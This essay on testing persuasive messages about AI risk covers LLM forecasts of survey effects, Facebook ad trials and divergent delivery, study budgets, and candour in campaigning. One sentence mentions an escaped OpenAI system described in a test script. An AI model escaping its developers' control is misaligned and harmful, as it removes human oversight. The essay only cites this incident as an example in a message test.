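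The forecasters may have been somewhat more accurate than they appeared, because the experiment measured the messages' effects imprecisely. It collected 67,215 answers for 172 messages, or fewer than 400 per message. If the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, even a perfect forecaster would have agreed with the measured order of two messages only about 62% of the time. This imprecision would also have hidden part of any advantage practitioners had over the public, though a large advantage should still have been visible.

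Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners predicted the messages' effects more accurately than laypeople did, though every group overestimated them. Expert judgement therefore has some value, but a campaigner's confidence in a message is a poor reason to skip testing it.

### Asking a language model

A language model can forecast a message's effect for far less than a survey costs. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate people's answers in each experiment, then predicted the effects by comparing the simulated groups. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual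 effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

A later version of the study appeared in *Nature*. The economist Steve Bickley writes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone. The exaggeration matters little to a campaign that only wants to rank its messages, since halving every forecast leaves the order unchanged.

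A bigger problem is that the 0.85 correlation covers experiments on many subjects. A model can score well by recognising which experiments had large effects, even if it can't tell which of two similar leaflets works better. If the true effects in such a collection have a standard deviation of 5 points, a correlation of 0.85 still leaves a typical forecast error of about 2.6 points, even after correcting for exaggeration. If the model then puts message A ahead of message B by 1 point, and its errors for the two are unrelated, A is better only about 61% of the time. Correlations were also lower in the researchers' second collection, of 15 very large studies, though still about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

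Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found larger errors when they simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages and exercises. Three small models reproduced individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions fitted to the human data, but their errors in the average treatment effects were twice as large as the regressions', at about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that made the simulated answers most realistic, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

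The errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 among the human participants but 0.39 in one model's answers. A campaign that relied on such a model might conclude that the leaflet that worries people most will also get the most signatures, which is the assumption it needs to test.

Results from other studies are also mixed. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments, with worse results on complex social issues. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), models reproduced the direction of several effects but differed on their size. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the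 interactions. A campaign should therefore be especially wary of forecasts about which groups will respond to which message. Several of these studies used old or small models, and the best current ones may do better.

Test results on AI risk are hard to forecast because so much changes from month to month. In Lehr and colleagues' (2024) tests, ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. A model trained before summer 2026 would have no information about the escaped OpenAI system in Engagious' second script. The campaign could describe the incident in its prompt, but the forecast would still depend on a guess about how many people had heard of it and what they thought of it.

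Forecasts are more useful for choosing which messages to test than for replacing the test. The campaign could draft 30 leaflets, have a model and a few colleagues rank them, and test the top few on people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose using predictions to make the results from human participants more precise, and provide software for dividing a budget between predictions and participants.

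### Repairs that need few extra people

Messages A and B each have only one wording, so a difference in their results could come from one clumsy sentence. The campaign could write ten leaflets for each frame and show each reader one at random, keeping the total number of readers the same. Argyle and colleagues suggest having language models produce many variations of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format, so that researchers can separate the effect of the frame from the quirks of a single text. Somebody should still edit the leaflets, because the model's writing patterns will appear in all ten and won't average out.

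Publishing the plan before collecting any answers also costs almost nothing. The plan should name the main outcome, the comparison, the number of participants and the rule for choosing a leaflet. Without a fixed sample size, a campaign could check its results after every few hundred answers and stop as soon as its favourite is significantly ahead. If the leaflets are equally good and the campaign checks five times at equal intervals, it has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with 5% if it checks only once.

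The campaign should shrink its estimates to correct for luck and, if it can afford to, test the winning message again on new people. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a COVID-19 study, retested a message about reciprocity that had seemed to work. The second test, run about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, found no significant effect. The first result may have been luck, or Americans' views of the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime. Both could happen to a campaign on AI, so it should retest an old winner after a major incident.

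### Six adverts on Facebook

A survey can't show which message makes people stop scrolling. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) tested this with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion by showing adverts to more than 350,000 Facebook users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. The adverts ran for a week before a talk in each city and invited people to register interest. The six versions paired an exhortation or a polite request with a picture of flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people.

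In the trial where focus groups had preferred the polite request, the exhortation, which included the phrase "don't stand by idly", drew more clicks, especially beside the flood. Survey answers can be a better guide than those focus groups were. *Predicting the performance of Facebook advertisements about climate change using self-report data* reports that when the proportion of people who said they would share a post was 10 percentage points higher, actual shares were 55% higher.

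In an interview about the trial, Shreedhar (2026) cautions that the researchers couldn't measure who came to the talks, and that someone can click without attending. Response was highest in Birmingham and lowest in Cardiff, although Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding. Shreedhar advises testing by location, but with only three cities, nobody can tell which of their many differences mattered.

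Advertising platforms create a further problem because they choose who sees each version. When Facebook has space for an advert, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach the person viewing the page. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how that person will respond. In an ordinary A/B test, which compares two versions of an advert, the platform randomly decides which version each person is eligible to see. The auction then determines which of those people see it, so the two versions can reach different kinds of people, an effect researchers call divergent delivery.

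A platform's choice of who sees each message can reverse a test's result. In this invented example, message A has a higher click rate than message B both among people who already worry about AI and among everyone else. But the platform shows B mostly to worried people, because they are four times as likely as others to click on it, so B can have the higher click rate overall.

| | Message A | Message B |
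|---|---|---|
| Click rate among worried people | 5% | 4% |
| Click rate among everyone else | 2% | 1% |
| Worried people's share of the audience | 20% | 80% |
| Click rate the campaign sees | 2.6% | 3.4% |

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found divergent delivery in a recruitment campaign for the city of Detroit. All 14 adverts had the same target audience on Facebook, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw adverts for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw adverts for a patrol officer. A campaign could adjust for this small gap, but Braun and Schwartz warn that the platform also selects on traits it doesn't report to advertisers.

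Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Facebook's owner, Meta, had access to those traits. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, they compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, and 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 "lift" tests, which compare people eligible to see an advert with a control group that can't see it, only 0.16% of the differences exceeded that threshold. A lift test can therefore show whether message A works on the people Facebook picks for it. But running one for each message doesn't make A and B comparable, because Facebook may pick different people for B.

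Burtch and colleagues found that advertisers can reduce the problem by giving every version the same audience, budget, bid and schedule, choosing the placement themselves, showing each person the advert about once, and asking Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking clicks or sales. They found no sign of imbalance in the 20 past tests that came closest to this setup, or in one they ran themselves. This evidence is encouraging but thin, and they say no setup guarantees balance.

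The effect of divergent delivery on the Extinction Rebellion trial depends on the trial's settings. LSE reports that users aged 45 and over were more likely to click, so a version that Facebook showed to more of them would have had an advantage.

A campaign that plans to run its adverts on Facebook can often accept this, since the test shows how each advert and its audience perform together. But the result is a poor guide to which leaflet to post through doors. To compare leaflets, the campaign could itself randomly choose which homes get each version, print a different web address for the petition on each version, and count the signatures.

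### Two leaflets and $13,175

Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund gives a realistic budget. It includes $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for studies in the United States and Britain, with eight groups in each study. The 1,600 is probably per country, because the cheaper version of the project had about 1,500 people in one country. If so, each participant would cost about $4.12 and each group would have 200 people. Two messages would then have to differ by about 14 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

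With the same money, the campaign could recruit 3,200 people to test messages A and B. The table compares three ways to use this sample. It assumes that A is truly 1 point better, that participants state their views before and after reading, and that their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. A second survey costs the same per person as the first, and 69% of people return for it.

| Design | People per group at the start | Chance of picking A | What the campaign gives up |
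|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and a control group | 1,067 | 79% | Knowing whether the effect lasts |
| A and B only | 1,600 | 83% | Knowing whether either leaflet helps |
| A, B and a control group, surveyed again after a month | 631 | 73% | Precision in both surveys |

Dropping the control group would improve the campaign's choice of leaflet only slightly. With a control group, the campaign has about a two-in-three chance of detecting A's 3-point effect and some protection against printing a leaflet that backfires.

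The second survey wouldn't be worth paying for here. The two leaflets raise support by an average of 2.5 points. If half of that remained after a month, the estimate would have a 95% interval from about −2 to 5 points, so the campaign couldn't tell whether any effect was left. Detecting the remaining effect with 80% power would cost about $174,000. The same survey would be worth running for a long video that moved opinion by 10 points, because it would probably detect the effect if half of it remained.

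The campaign should therefore run the first design and end it with a real petition. Adding the petition requires no extra participants, but if about a quarter of participants sign, the test will reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more between the leaflets.

Anyone running a message test also has to decide how many wordings of each frame to use. Suppose one frame is 1 point better than another on average, and wordings of the same frame vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. In a test with about 1,070 readers per frame, the better frame would score higher about 70% of the time with one wording per frame and 77% of the time with ten. But with ten, each wording would have only about 107 readers, too few to pick the best one. A campaign with two finished leaflets should therefore test those two, while a funder who wants to advise other groups on frames should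 pay for ten wordings of each.

Whether to test depends on how many leaflets the campaign will send. Picking A 79% of the time, instead of half the time as with a coin toss, raises support among readers by an extra 0.29 points. If 5% of recipients read the leaflet, that is about 14 more supporters per 100,000 copies. If copies cost 30 cents each to print and deliver, the campaign could instead spend the test's $13,175 on another 44,000 copies and gain about 55 supporters. The test is the better purchase only for a campaign sending more than about 380,000 copies. If the leaflets' effects were 4 points and 1 point, the threshold would be about 75,000 copies. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* that the gains from testing go mainly to campaigns with enough money to show their adverts widely.

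### Saying what you believe

A campaign could follow all this advice and still object to choosing its message based on test results. If its staff fear human extinction, but messages about extinction score badly, as they did in Social Change Lab's trial, the staff could end up talking about something that worries them much less.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that more people should say what they believe about the danger, loudly and often, perhaps especially if they work in AI policy. His reason is that listeners pick up on social cues. They learn that believing AI will kill everyone is shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious.

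If Soares is right that it matters whether a speaker seems ashamed or confident, most message tests miss something important, because a paragraph in a survey has no speaker. But the argument rests largely on Soares' own conversations, and people who agree to discuss AI danger with the head of MIRI are an unusual audience. Kestin and Soares' Harvard audience gave higher estimates of the danger after hearing the case put bluntly, but nobody gave a similar audience a gentler version. Researchers could test the claim by filming one speaker giving the same talk twice, once confidently and once apologetically. Some people who share Soares' worries think it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener.

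Testing and candour conflict less if the campaign first decides what it believes and uses tests only to explain those beliefs better. A test can show that readers misunderstand an analogy, or that they think "safety testing" means checking chatbots for rude language. After people read a leaflet, the campaign could ask them to say in their own words what the campaign fears and wants, and reject any leaflet that leaves them with the wrong idea, however much support it wins. That would include a leaflet about jobs that was accurate in every sentence but left readers unaware that the campaign's main concern was extinction.

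Some campaigners defend that kind of leaflet by arguing that people who join because of jobs or deepfakes will later listen to arguments about extinction, much as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to care about animals. One PauseAI organiser gave up this view after about a year. The group had approached a Facebook community of about 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art and got no response, and its media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser now wants the group to lead with extinction in everything it does.

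That experience suggests that recruiting people through nearer harms is harder than it sounds. Hardly anyone joined, so it tells us much less about whether those who do join later change their minds. The two questions need separate answers. If a leaflet about jobs recruits 40 people per 1,000 readers and a quarter of them come to worry about extinction, the campaign gains 10 members with that worry. A leaflet about extinction that recruits only 15 people per 1,000 gains more if 12 of them stay.

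A campaign could settle this for its own leaflets by sending each to a random half of its mailing list, then sending both halves the same material about extinction over the next six months. It should then compare everyone in the two halves, including those who never joined, because the two leaflets will have recruited different kinds of people.
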